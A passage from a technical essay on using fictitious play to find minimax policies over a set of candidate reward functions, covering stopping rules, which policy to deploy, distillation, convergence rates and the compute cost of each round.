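| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

In the first run, the gap reaches zero in round 4, which proves that the average policy is minimax, so the designer can stop. In the second run, the average policy in round 4 is also minimax, but the average prior still puts all its probability on r2. The gap is 0.25 in that round and 0.5 in round 6, so the designer can't tell that the average policy was already minimax in round 4.

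The remedy is to keep the highest floor and the lowest ceiling found so far. Robinson notes that the value lies between the floor from any round and the ceiling from any other. In the second run, the floor of 0.75 from round 4 and the ceiling of 0.80 from round 5 confine the value to a range of 0.05. A designer with a tolerance of 0.1 could therefore stop after round 5, whereas someone who looked only at the current round's gap would have to continue past round 8. By round 8 the lowest ceiling is also 0.75, which proves that the average policy from round 4 was optimal. The designer has to keep the policies that made up the best average so far, which here are the first four.

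When the policy step uses reinforcement learning, the ceiling is less reliable than the floor. The floor is the return of an actual policy, subject only to sampling error. The ceiling is supposed to be the best return that any policy can reach, but an imperfect learner falls short of it, so the measured gap is smaller than the true one. Suppose that after round 1 the learner trains on r2 but gets stuck on arm A and never tries B. It earns 0, so the measured ceiling is 0. Since the floor is also 0, the stopping rule is met, and the algorithm returns a policy with a guaranteed return of only 0.

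## Which policy should be returned at the end?

When the loop stops, the designer has a set of past policies and an average prior, and must choose a policy to deploy. Eysenbach and colleagues train one more policy, Bayes-optimal for the average prior, and return it as the minimax policy. They reason that the average prior converges to the least favourable prior, and that the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior is minimax. This works in their 21-armed bandit but fails in the two-arm example.

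### Why one more best response can guarantee nothing

In the two-arm example, both arms are Bayes-optimal under the least favourable prior, so training on that prior does not favour the minimax mixture over either arm. If the learner converges to one arm, its worst-case return is 0 instead of 3/4.

An average prior that is only close to least favourable is no better, because it makes one arm the unique best response. After seven rounds of the first run in the previous section, r1 has probability 1/7, and the average reward is 3/7 for A and 6/7 for B. The final step therefore returns B, which earns 0 under r1, while the average policy at that point guarantees 0.71. After six rounds of the other run, r1 has probability 1/3, so the final step returns A, which earns 0 under r2. More rounds bring the prior closer to least favourable, but the final step still returns a single arm.

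The theorem that Eysenbach and colleagues cite from James Berger requires an equilibrium prior and, like Wald's test, also requires the policy's average return under that prior to equal its worst-case return. The paper states this equality, in terms of risk, as a definition of a "least favourable" prior, but whether it holds also depends on the policy. For the same prior, one Bayes-optimal policy can satisfy it while another does not.

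Every minimax policy is Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior, though the converse does not hold in general. A minimax policy earns at least v under any prior, and no policy can earn more than v under this one. So if only one policy is Bayes-optimal for this prior, it must be minimax.

That condition is restrictive. With a known reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so a unique best response must be deterministic. Uniqueness can therefore make the final step correct only in games where some deterministic policy is minimax. If the policy player needs to randomise, several deterministic policies tie under the least favourable prior, and none of them is minimax. The failure in the two-arm example doesn't depend on the particular numbers 3 and 1.

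McMahan and colleagues noted in 2003 that a deterministic best response to the equilibrium mixture of costs does not, in general, form an equilibrium with that mixture. Eysenbach and Levine make a similar point in an appendix, where they say that the robust policy is optimal for an average of the candidate rewards but may not be the only optimal policy.

Ties can also cause trouble when no randomising is needed. In the navigation tasks of Eysenbach and colleagues, each of the 18 candidate rewards pays for progress towards a goal and adds or subtracts 10 for each step inside one of nine zones. Suppose some route reaches the goal without entering any zone. That route is minimax, since no route can earn more than full progress under a candidate that penalises a zone. Under a uniform prior over the 18 candidates, the bonuses and penalties cancel and every route to the goal ties. This prior is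 least favourable, because the route around the zones earns the same under every candidate, but a policy trained on it could drive straight through a zone. (The prior that their algorithm found puts a lot of weight on penalties in the corner and centre zones, so it does give the learner some reason to avoid them.)

### The 21-armed bandit, where the step works

In the bandit, arm a earns −(a − g)² when the goal is g. If the goal has mean m and variance s² under the prior, the expected reward of arm a is

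−(a − m)² − s².

The best response is therefore the arm closest to the mean goal, which is arm 14 under the uniform prior. The paper mistakenly names arm 16 as the best response and arm 11, instead of arm 10, as the minimax arm. Both do worse than the correct arms. Arm 16 averages −31.0 under the uniform prior, and arm 11 earns −121 when the goal is 0. Counting the arms from 1 can't explain both mistakes, because it would turn arm 10 into arm 11 but arm 14 into arm 15, not arm 16.

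The true minimax arm, arm 10, leads to the least favourable prior. It is never more than 10 away from the goal, so no prior can push the best achievable return below −100. A prior can hold the return down to −100 only by putting all its probability on goals exactly 10 away from arm 10, which are 0 and 20. With half on each, arm a earns

−a²/2 − (20 − a)²/2 = −100 − (a − 10)².

Arm 10 earns −100 and every other arm earns less, so arm 10 is the unique best response. Its average return under the prior equals its worst-case return, which satisfies Berger's condition, and the final step correctly returns it.

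Because the arms are whole numbers, a range of priors around the even split is least favourable. Arm 10 stays closest to the mean goal as long as the mean is between 9.5 and 10.5, which holds for any prior that puts between 0.475 and 0.525 on goal 0 and the rest on goal 20. The average prior in fictitious play therefore only has to get close to the even split. The tie problem returns at the ends of the range. With 0.475 on goal 0, arm 11 ties with arm 10 on average, but its worst case is −121.

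The step works here because arm 10 is a compromise between the two extreme goals. It earns −100 under both, while tossing a coin between arms 0 and 20 earns −200 on average under either. The two-arm example has no arm between A and B, so the policy player can only compromise by mixing. Eysenbach and colleagues report that fictitious play finds the minimax policy in their bandit, but this is weak evidence for the final step because the bandit doesn't need a mixed policy.

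### Making the best response unique

One fix is to change the game so that ties can't occur. Eysenbach and Levine point out that adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting randomly, gives every reward function exactly one optimal policy. They leave open which other bonuses would also do this.

The bonus has to be part of the game from the start. If the designer adds it only to the final step of the two-arm example, the learner faces two arms with the same average reward and a bonus for randomness. The learner then pulls each arm half the time and guarantees 1/2, which is better than 0 but less than 3/4.

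When the bonus applies throughout, the least favourable prior shifts to account for it. Let the bonus be α times the entropy of the policy, and let x be the probability of r1. The unique best response then pulls A with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp((1 − 4x)/α)).

With α = 0.1, the least favourable prior has x ≈ 0.2225 instead of 0.25, and the best response to it has p = 1/4, which is exactly the minimax mixture.

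Regularisation does not bias the equilibrium in this example, but Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022) note in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* that it generally does. (A mean field game is a game with so many players that each one responds only to the distribution of the others.) In the reward game, the loss in the guarantee is at most α times the largest possible entropy, so a small α keeps the bias small. But a small α also makes the final policy very sensitive to errors in the prior. With α = 0.1, lowering x by 0.01 reduces p to 0.18 and the guarantee from 0.75 to 0.55.

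### Returning the average policy

The simplest fix is to return the average policy, which Robinson's theorem covers. This works even when the best response isn't unique, and the loop already gives the designer the average policy's worst-case return. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) recommends the same for mean field games, where the average is naturally expected to converge but the last best response is not.

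To deploy the average policy as it stands, the designer has to keep the past policies. Laurière and colleagues object that memory then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, that each policy may be a large network, and that harder tasks are likely to need more rounds. How much this matters depends on the network's size. The poker network in Heinrich and Silver's *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) had roughly 1.9 million parameters, so a hundred copies would take up about 750 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A hundred copies of a billion-parameter network would take up 400 gigabytes. Acting doesn't take more computation in either case, because only one network runs in each episode.

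The same choice arises in counterfactual regret minimisation, a family of algorithms for games such as poker, because the average strategy is again the one that converges. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) trains an extra network to imitate the average. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) instead keeps the network from every round and draws one at the start of each game, which avoids the imitation error. *DREAM* (2020) describes the extra disk space as a minor drawback and mentions storing only a random sample of the networks as an alternative.

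If the list of candidate rewards is short, the designer can discard most of the policies without weakening the guarantee, which depends only on each policy's expected returns under the k candidates. A small linear program can use these returns to find the weights that give the best worst-case return, and at least one optimal solution uses at most k policies. With 18 candidates, the designer needs to keep at most 18 networks, however many rounds the loop ran. Their weighted mixture guarantees at least as much as the plain average of all the policies. McMahan and colleagues return a weighted set of this kind.

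### Turning the mixture into one policy

A single policy is easier to deploy and can give steadier results. Suppose an episode of the two-arm example consists of ten pulls under r1, and the policy can't observe its rewards. If the agent draws one arm at the start and sticks to it, it earns 30 with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 3/4. If it instead pulls A with probability 1/4 each time, it still earns 7.5 on average, but its chance of earning nothing falls to about 6%. In *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, Qin, Pang and Yu (2019) similarly argue that a network that switches between past policies during a game performs more stably than one policy drawn for the whole game, with the same expected payoff in the long run.

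The designer can convert the mixture into a single Markov policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, by averaging the past policies' occupancy measures and normalising in each state, as with the coin toss in the corridor. This policy has the same return as the mixture under every candidate reward. Eysenbach and Levine use this fact in their Theorem B.5 to show that a mixture of policies does no better than the best single Markov policy. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) uses the same construction to merge the policies from a training run. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) states the same result for continuous state spaces.

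Writing dπt(s) for the expected number of visits that πt makes to state s, we can write the converted policy as

π(a | s) = (the sum over t of dπt(s) πt(a | s)) / (the sum over t of dπt(s)).

In each state, the converted policy averages the past policies' action probabilities, weighting each policy by how often it visits that state. In the corridor, "always stop" never reaches the second door, so its action there gets no weight. A plain average gives that action half the weight, which halves the return.

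The two kinds of mixing also produce different policies, with different costs, in *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (2018), which applies both to two policies for a simulated queue.

Averaging network parameters doesn't work either. For example, a policy might have a single parameter θ and pull A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). A mixture of one policy with θ = 5 and three with θ = −5 pulls A about a quarter of the time. Their average parameter is −2.5, and a policy with that parameter pulls A only 7.6% of the time and guarantees 0.23. In larger networks the result is even harder to predict, since two networks can compute the same policy with their hidden units in a different order. Laurière and colleagues say that there is no easy and efficient way to sum neural networks.

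The conversion is exact only because every candidate reward shares the same dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine state their theorem for adversaries that also choose the dynamics, but it fails in that case. Suppose the agent makes two choices and earns 1 for "left, left" under one set of dynamics and for "right, right" under the other. Under both, the wrong first choice ends the episode, and the correct one leads to the same second state. Tossing a fair coin once at the start to choose between "always left" and "always right" earns 1/2 on average under either set of dynamics. A single policy that depends only on the current state can guarantee at most 1/4.

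### Distilling the mixture into one network

In a large task, the designer can't compute the occupancy measures but can sample from them. The designer runs every past policy for the same number of episodes, records the states and actions, and trains a new network to predict the action from the state. The usual training loss is the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. In each state, the best prediction is the recorded frequency of each action, which estimates the formula above. Running whole episodes supplies the visit weights automatically. If returns are discounted, a pair recorded at step t needs weight γ^t.

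In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) applied this kind of averaging to games with many moves, where it reduces the time and memory requirements from exponential to linear. Heinrich and Silver then used two neural networks for each player, one to learn a best response and one to imitate the player's past best responses. The second network learns from a fixed-size memory. Once the memory is full, the nth entry replaces a random old one with probability (memory size)/n, so every past entry is equally likely to still be there. When they kept only the most recent entries instead, learning diverged in a small poker game. Later systems use a similar design, including *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (2025) and *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to box.

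Distillation saves memory at deployment, when the designer can delete the stored training data and keep one network, but it doesn't necessarily save memory during training. For limit Texas hold'em, Heinrich and Silver stored 30 million entries, each with 288 yes-or-no inputs. Even at one bit per input, these entries take up about 1.1 gigabytes, which is more than the memory needed for a hundred copies of the network. Laurière and colleagues report that the memory their version uses grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

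Distillation is easier in the reward game than in poker. A poker player trains against the opponent's average strategy, so the imitating network has to be ready during training, and its errors affect the rest of training. In the reward game, the prior player needs only the average policy's k returns, so the designer can distil once, after the last round, and any error affects only the final policy.

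The final network must also stay stochastic. Eysenbach and Levine observe that many papers train a stochastic policy and then evaluate its deterministic version. In the two-arm example, the deterministic version of the minimax policy would always choose arm B, with a guarantee of 0. In the small poker game, where Heinrich and Silver measured the worst case, the deterministic strategy from ordinary deep Q-learning was highly exploitable. In limit hold'em, always taking the most probable action of their average strategy reduced its loss to a strong program from about 50 to about 20 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, but this measures performance against only one opponent.

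A designer can check a distilled network before using it by running one batch of episodes and measuring the network's return under all k candidates. The lowest return should be close to the worst-case return of the mixture the network imitates. If it is much lower, the designer can train the network on more data or deploy the stored policies instead.

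## How many rounds does fictitious play need?

Every round of fictitious play in the reward game includes a full training run, so it matters how many rounds a useful policy takes. Robinson's theorem guarantees only that the equilibrium gap converges to zero. Her proof also gives a rate of convergence, but a very slow one, and for decades nobody knew how close the true rate was to it.

The easiest quantity to follow is the total gap, which is t times the equilibrium gap after t rounds. It is the highest total that any single policy would have earned against all the prior player's past choices, minus the lowest total that the past policies earned together under any single candidate reward. The literature on online learning calls this the players' combined regret. The equilibrium gap goes to zero exactly when the total gap grows more slowly than t.

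### What Robinson's proof gives

Robinson divides the play into stretches of L rounds. Let a be the largest payoff in absolute value, and let ε be the gap we want to reach.

In some stretches of *L* rounds, every pure strategy of both players is a best response at least once. The running totals of all the policies must be close together at the end of such a stretch, because each was the highest at some point in it and no total moves by more than *a* per round. The same goes for the reward functions. Robinson shows that the total gap is then at most 4*aL*, however many rounds came before the stretch.

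In each of the remaining stretches, at least one pure strategy is never a best response. Deleting it would change nothing during that stretch, so the players are in effect playing a smaller game. The proof is by induction on the size of the game, so we can assume the theorem holds for the smaller game. If L is large enough, the total gap then grows by at most εL/2 over the stretch.

So the total gap either drops to 4aL or less, or grows by at most ε/2 per round. After t rounds it is at most about 4aL + εt/2, which is below εt once t exceeds 8aL/ε.

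The rate comes from following this induction back to the start. Adding one pure strategy to either side multiplies the number of rounds by a factor proportional to 1/ε. A game with one pure strategy on each side has no gap to close, and a game with m and n pure strategies is m + n − 2 additions away from it. The number of rounds is therefore of order (1/ε)^(m+n−2), or equivalently

gap after t rounds = O(t^(−1/(m+n−2))).

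Robinson didn't state this rate, and later papers usually credit it to Shapiro (1958) as well. For the two-arm example the exponent is 1/2, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. For the bandit with 21 arms and 11 possible goals the exponent is 1/30, so halving the gap could take 2^30 (about a billion) times as many rounds.

### Karlin's conjecture

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap falls like 1/√t in every finite zero-sum game, up to a constant that may depend on the game.

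Rock-paper-scissors shows where a square root might come from. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, writes out the play when both sides start with rock and break ties in a fixed order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The total gap rises by a roughly constant amount with each run, but each run is two rounds longer than the one before. After j runs, t = j² rounds have passed and the total gap is proportional to j, or √t. Wang's formulas give a gap of 4/(3√t) after t = 9k² rounds.

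There was other evidence for the conjecture. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, point out that a close relative of fictitious play, which adds random noise to the totals before choosing, converges at a rate of 1/√t. A continuous-time version converges faster, at 1/t. They then refute the conjecture as Karlin stated it, with players free to break ties in any way.

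Daskalakis and Pan use the n-by-n identity matrix, which as a reward game has n arms and n candidate rewards. Arm i yields 1 under ri and 0 under the others, and at equilibrium both players mix evenly. Ties are frequent because the payoffs are only 0 and 1, and Daskalakis and Pan break them in each round to keep the gap large. With two arms, the gap falls like 1/√t. For three arms, they make one player's counts equal, follow the slow two-arm run on two of the arms until the counts are equal again, and repeat. The four-arm run contains three-arm runs in the same way. With n arms, the gap falls only like t^(−1/n), so reducing it tenfold with ten arms takes ten billion times as many rounds.

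The slow convergence requires a tie-breaking rule designed to slow later rounds, which nobody would program by accident. In preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking, Daskalakis and Pan found convergence consistent with a 1/√t rate on these games and on games with random payoffs. The weak conjecture, that the rate is 1/√t when ties are broken at random or in a fixed order, remained open.

For a while, the results supported it. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved the 1/√t rate for every game in which each arm has a positive payoff under exactly one candidate, provided each player always breaks ties in the same order. These games include the identity matrix and the two-arm example. The bound grows with the largest payoff but not with the number of arms. The proof resembles the one for rock-paper-scissors. Play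 goes through pairs of phases, the total gap rises by at most a constant in each pair, and each pair lasts at least as long as the current total gap. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved the same rate for a family of larger rock-paper-scissors games, under any tie-breaking rule, as long as both players start with the same strategy.

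### Slow games without ties

Wang then refuted the weak conjecture too. His game has ten pure strategies on each side, no ties after the first move, and a gap that falls like t^(−1/3). Nine of the strategies form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting totals. Play stays in one copy for a long phase, moves to the next, and eventually returns to the first. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the total gap grows ever more slowly as the runs lengthen. In Wang's game, the payoffs between copies counteract this slowdown, so each phase adds to the total gap as if the game had just restarted.

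A bandit with ten arms and ten candidate rewards can have any ten-by-ten table of payoffs, so Wang's game can arise as a reward game. From his formulas, fictitious play needs about 54 million rounds to reach a gap of 0.001 in this game, against 1.8 million in rock-paper-scissors, which is slower but not disastrous.

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) show that no fixed exponent, however small, works for all games. For every whole number d ≥ 2, they construct a game with (d + 1)² − 5 pure strategies per player in which the gap falls like t^(−1/d), again without ties after the first move. The rate is t^(−1/4) with 20 strategies and t^(−1/5) with 31. They also had the construction checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

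This result is a weaker warning to someone running the algorithm than it sounds. The first full phase of the 20-strategy game takes about 10^67 rounds, and the nonzero payoffs in the 11-strategy game range from about 10^−23 to 3 million. The paper doesn't claim that such extreme numbers are necessary, only that they make the proof work. Even with a smaller exponent, the gap may be no larger at any number of rounds a computer could reach. The 1/√t rate therefore isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary reward set, but it remains a reasonable guess for one that wasn't built to make convergence slow. It is still unknown which properties of a game guarantee that rate.

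Even when the gap goes to zero, the average policy need not converge. If a game has several minimax policies, the average can keep drifting among them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games in which this happens under every tie-breaking rule. The drift doesn't reduce the worst-case return, but it makes "stop when the policy stops changing" a bad stopping rule.

### A million parameters and the footnote's bound

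Eysenbach and colleagues apply the worst-case rate to neural networks in a footnote. They count every setting of the parameters as a pure strategy, and conclude that a network with a million 32-bit parameters needs on the order of

(1/ε)^(32^1,000,000)

rounds. The arithmetic is wrong. A 32-bit number has 2^32 possible values, not 32, so a million of them have (2^32)^1,000,000 = 2^32,000,000 settings. The footnote's figure equals only 2^5,000,000. The correct exponent has about 9.6 million digits instead of 1.5 million, so the bound is even worse than the paper says.

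But neither number is much use to a designer. The bound depends on the number of rows in the payoff table, and each row contains only a policy's k returns, one for each candidate reward. If two networks have the same k returns, their rows are identical, and removing one doesn't change the play. A policy that isn't a best response to any prior can also be removed, since the learner would never choose it.

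In the two-arm example, any network, however large, pulls A with some probability. Its return under any prior lies between those of the two arms, so the learner never needs more than two rows. The exponent in the number of rounds falls from about 2^32,000,000 to 2. The mismatch is even larger with only one candidate reward, because the bound is still enormous although the first training run solves the game.

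In a realistic task, many different combinations of the k returns will each be best for some prior, so Robinson's exponent may still make the bound too weak to be useful after all the duplicates are removed. This is a weakness of the bound more than of the method. The average policy's returns and the average prior are each k numbers, whatever the size of the network, and some other algorithms for this game have guarantees that depend on k rather than on the number of policies. The designer can also see whether the gap is shrinking while the loop runs, so they don't need a worst-case bound to decide when to stop.

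For planning, 1/√t is the more useful rate. Even at that rate, each halving of the gap takes four times as many training runs.

### Faster variants

Continuous-time fictitious play achieves 1/t, and several recent variants try to recover that rate in discrete rounds.

Optimistic fictitious play counts the opponent's latest choice twice. If the prior player has picked r1 three times and r2 seven times, most recently r2, the learner trains on weights 3/11 and 8/11 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. This requires no extra training. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium has both players mixing, the total gap stays below a constant under this rule, so the gap falls like 1/t. For larger games it reports experiments but no proof. In runs of 10,000 rounds on 15-by-15 games, the total gap stayed roughly constant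 under the optimistic rule and grew roughly like √t under the ordinary one.

The theorem covers the two-arm example, which is small enough to work out exactly. In the table, ties go to A and r1, and every run starts with A. The two simultaneous versions also start with r1.

| Version | Gap after 25 rounds | After 99 rounds | After 399 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | 0.160 | 0.131 | 0.055 |
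| Simultaneous moves, optimistic | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| Taking turns | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Taking turns, as Eysenbach and colleagues' algorithm does, works better here, but partly by luck. With payoffs of 3 and 1, the run returns to the exact equilibrium every four rounds and starts afresh, so the total gap never exceeds 1. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in matching pennies, another two-by-two game, taking turns gives a total gap that grows at least as fast as √t from almost every starting point. So taking turns can improve the constant, but it doesn't reliably improve the exponent.

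In Cloud and colleagues' anticipatory fictitious play, each player works out how the opponent would respond to the current average, adds that response to the opponent's average, and responds to the result. The worst-case bound is the same as Robinson's, and the rate is 1/t on two narrow families of games. Each round needs two best responses per player, so they compare the methods at equal numbers of best responses. On 1,000 random 30-by-30 games, the anticipatory version was ahead in half after about six best responses and in practically all after 130.

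In the reward game, computing the prior player's extra response takes almost no compute, but the policy player's takes another training run, and the anticipatory version discards the resulting policy after using it. When the players take turns, the policy player gets its half of the anticipation without extra training, because it trains on an average that already includes the prior player's reply to the current policies. It is unclear whether the prior player's half is worth doubling the amount of training.

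The same difficulty affects a variant that chooses the weight of the newest choice in each round. Ordinary fictitious play sets this weight to 1/t. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead pick the weight that makes the gap smallest, subject to a small minimum because the method can otherwise get stuck at a tie. They prove a rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the game, and in their experiments on random games the gap is roughly proportional to the number of strategies divided by t. With a payoff table, trying many weights takes little compute. In the reward game, each trial weight gives a different average prior, and computing the gap requires another training run to find the best policy for that prior. A designer could approximate the ceiling using only the policies trained so far, but the proof wouldn't cover that approximation.

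### When the best responses are inexact

All these rates assume exact best responses. Weakened fictitious play, which van der Genugten introduced in 2000, allows each player any strategy whose return is within ε of the best, as *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out. Leslie and Collins (2006) generalised it further. In their version, the update in round t is

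new average = (1 − αt) × (old average) + αt × (a response within εt of the best + noise).

Ordinary fictitious play uses weights αt = 1/t, with no error and no noise. Leslie and Collins require the weights to shrink to zero while adding up to infinity, the errors εt to shrink to zero, and the noise to average out over long stretches. *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) restates the theorem that, under these conditions, the averages converge to the set of equilibria in any two-player zero-sum game.

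Early training runs can therefore be short and sloppy, but later ones have to become more and more accurate. The designer can also set αt = 2/(t + 1), which weights each policy in proportion to its round number, so badly trained early policies fade from the mixture sooner.

The theorem gives no convergence rate and doesn't specify how quickly the errors must shrink. For a related kind of game, *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games* (2019) finds that the errors average out if each approximate best response also behaves much like the exact one. Without that extra condition, its bound requires the error in round n to shrink faster than 1/n. The condition on behaviour is demanding in the reward game. Near the least favourable prior of the two-arm example, arms A and B have almost the same average return, so a learner that confuses them makes only a tiny error, even though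 their returns under r1 are 3 and 0.

What if the errors never vanish, because every run gets the same training budget? *Nash without Numbers* (2026) gives a guarantee for this case. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and an error of at most δ in every round, each player's average after T rounds is within

(T + 1)/(2T) + δ/2

of a best response to the other's. However long the players continue, this never falls below half the range of payoffs. In the two-arm example, half the range is 1.5, which is twice the value of the game, so the guarantee is empty.

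A much better bound holds if the learner's errors are consistent. Suppose it always picks the policy with the highest return plus a fixed bonus b(π) between 0 and ε, as might happen if some policies are easier to learn than others. Its choices are then exact best responses in an altered game, where each policy's return includes its bonus under every candidate. Robinson's theorem applies to this game, whose value is at least v. Removing the bonuses lowers the average policy's worst-case return by at most ε, so the designer gets at least v − ε in the limit.

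The loss can be smaller than that. In the two-arm example, a bonus of 0.1 for arm A moves the average prior from 0.25 on r1 to 0.225, but the average policy still pulls A a quarter of the time and guarantees 0.75. Errors in measuring the returns do more damage. If the designer overestimates every return under r1 by 0.1, the prior player picks r1 too seldom and the average policy pulls A with probability 0.225. That policy guarantees only 0.675, but the designer calculates a guarantee of 0.775, which is more than any policy can guarantee.

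Smoothing also causes an error that persists. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies players who see only their own payoffs and shift gradually towards a smoothed best response, which gives every action some probability. With a fixed amount of smoothing, the players approach a point that differs from the true equilibrium, called a Nash distribution. They can get within ε of it using on the order of 1/ε samples. For a true equilibrium, the paper's best bound for a version with extra exploration is of order 1/ε^8, up to logarithmic factors.

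The designer can bound the effect of the errors afterwards, whatever pattern they follow. Suppose the learner's policy for the current average prior falls short of the best possible return by at most ε. The true ceiling is then at most the measured ceiling plus ε, so, ignoring sampling error, the average policy's guarantee is within the measured gap plus ε of the best possible. Errors in earlier rounds need no extra term because the floor already reflects them. It therefore makes sense to use the longest training run for the round that supplies the ceiling, and to repeat it from several random starting points in case one run gets stuck.

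## What does a round cost in reinforcement learning, and what do the shortcuts give up?

In each round of fictitious play, the designer uses the simulator first to train a policy on the average prior, then to run that policy for some episodes and measure its return under all k candidates. The prior player's choice needs no simulation. Training takes nearly all the compute, so the usual shortcuts are to train less or reuse more, and some of them lose the convergence guarantee.

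### A budget in environment steps

An environment step is one action by the agent and the simulator's response to it. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) trained each policy for a million steps on a simulated robot arm. At that rate, a hundred rounds take 100 million steps.

Evaluation costs much less. Suppose the designer wants the average policy's return under each of 18 candidates to within 5% of the range of possible returns, with 95% confidence in all 18 estimates at once. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, asks for about 1,316 episodes. The running averages pool the episodes from every round, so a hundred rounds need only 14 episodes each. (For comparison, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses between 20 and 1,000 trajectories, depending on the simulated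 environment, to estimate a single policy's worst case.)

| Item | Steps per round | Steps for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 14 evaluation episodes of 100 steps | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Prior player's choice | 0 | 0 |
| Five extra runs on the final average prior, for the ceiling | – | 5,000,000 |

The total is about 105 million steps. Halving the gap at the 1/√t rate would take 400 rounds, or about 400 million steps.

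This much training is practical in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot. Lee and colleagues also trained on a real three-fingered robot hand, where 100,000 steps took about nine hours. At that rate, a hundred rounds of 100,000 steps each would take more than five weeks of continuous running, and a hundred rounds of a million steps each would take over a year.

### Why the measured ceiling certifies nothing by itself

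An imperfect training run gives only a lower bound on the true ceiling, and the designer cannot directly tell how far the measured ceiling is below the true one.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured this error in games where the exact exploitability is known. Exploitability is what a perfect opponent could win from a fixed strategy, and it plays the same role as the equilibrium gap. The researchers trained opponents with search and neural networks and compared their winnings with the exact figure. In two small games, the trained opponents won 86% to 97% of it. In a larger poker game, they won 99% of it against a player who acts at random but only 69% against one who always calls.

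Local best response, a poker heuristic that looks one action ahead and needs less computation, had the opposite weakness. It recovered 99% against the player who always calls but only 65% against the random one. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a poker benchmark, offers both kinds of test and describes the heuristic as a lower bound. Running several tests and keeping the highest result improves the estimate, but it is still a lower bound.

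These percentages don't carry over directly to the reward game, where the floor involves no learning. But if a learner recovered only 69% of a true gap of 0.10, the designer would measure a gap of 0.069 and might stop too early.

The measured gap can also look good because the learner is bad. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, ran fictitious play on a simulated car race with several reinforcement learning algorithms. With two standard ones, TD3 and SAC, measured exploitability appeared to converge. Yet the TD3 cars often drove in loops without getting round the track, and the SAC cars frequently left it. Karthikeyan and Pant attribute this to policies that lock on to a single mode of behaviour. A learner that can't race well is also unlikely to find the manoeuvres that would expose a bad racer, which would explain the low readings. (Their race isn't strictly zero-sum, so the theory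 wouldn't fully apply even with perfect learners.)

The designer can check a new policy against the old ones without taking any environment steps. The designer already has each past policy's k returns, and their weighted sum is that policy's return under the current average prior. If an old policy beats the new one, training has failed, and the old policy is the better response. The best stored policy always earns at least as much as the average policy, so using it as the response also keeps the measured gap from going negative. The check can't help when no stored policy is good, for example, when the learner has never tried arm B.

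A true upper bound on return has to come from outside training, and sometimes the task itself provides one. In the navigation tasks of Eysenbach and colleagues, the agent starts at (−4, −4), the goal is at (4, 4), and the progress rewards sum to the distance covered towards the goal. Without discounting, no policy can earn more than 8√2, about 11.3, under a reward that penalises a zone. A policy whose worst-case return is close to 11.3 is therefore close to minimax, and the designer can tell this without computing a best response.

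### What the shared dynamics save

Shortening every training run saves computation, but Karthikeyan and Pant point out that it fills the pool of past policies with under-trained ones. The reward game allows better shortcuts because only the reward changes between rounds.

Stored transitions stay valid from round to round because each records a state, an action and the next state, and the designer can compute its reward under any prior. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from other policies' experience, could therefore start round 100 with 99 million transitions already stored. This reduces the number of new steps needed, which matters most on a real robot. Updating the network still takes as much computation, and the old data may contain little information about places that no earlier policy had a reason to visit.

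The averaging also needs no extra samples. Qin and colleagues say that learning to beat a pool of past opponents takes a lot of experience, because the learner faces only one of them in each game. In the reward game, the learner can train on the exact average reward. Under the least favourable prior of the two-arm example, arm A always yields 0.75, whereas a learner that drew one candidate reward each time would see 3 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

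Starting each run from the previous round's policy helps too. The average prior moves by at most one part in t in round t, so a policy that was nearly optimal stays nearly optimal. Let R be the largest difference between two policies' returns under the same candidate. If the old policy fell short of the optimum by ε, then one round later it falls short by at most

ε + R/t.

In the two-arm example R is 3, so by round 100 an unchanged policy loses at most 0.03 per round. A designer could retrain only every tenth round, since the extra shortfall would be at most 9R/t. That shortfall shrinks to zero as t grows, which Leslie and Collins's theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this schedule reaches a given gap with fewer training runs.

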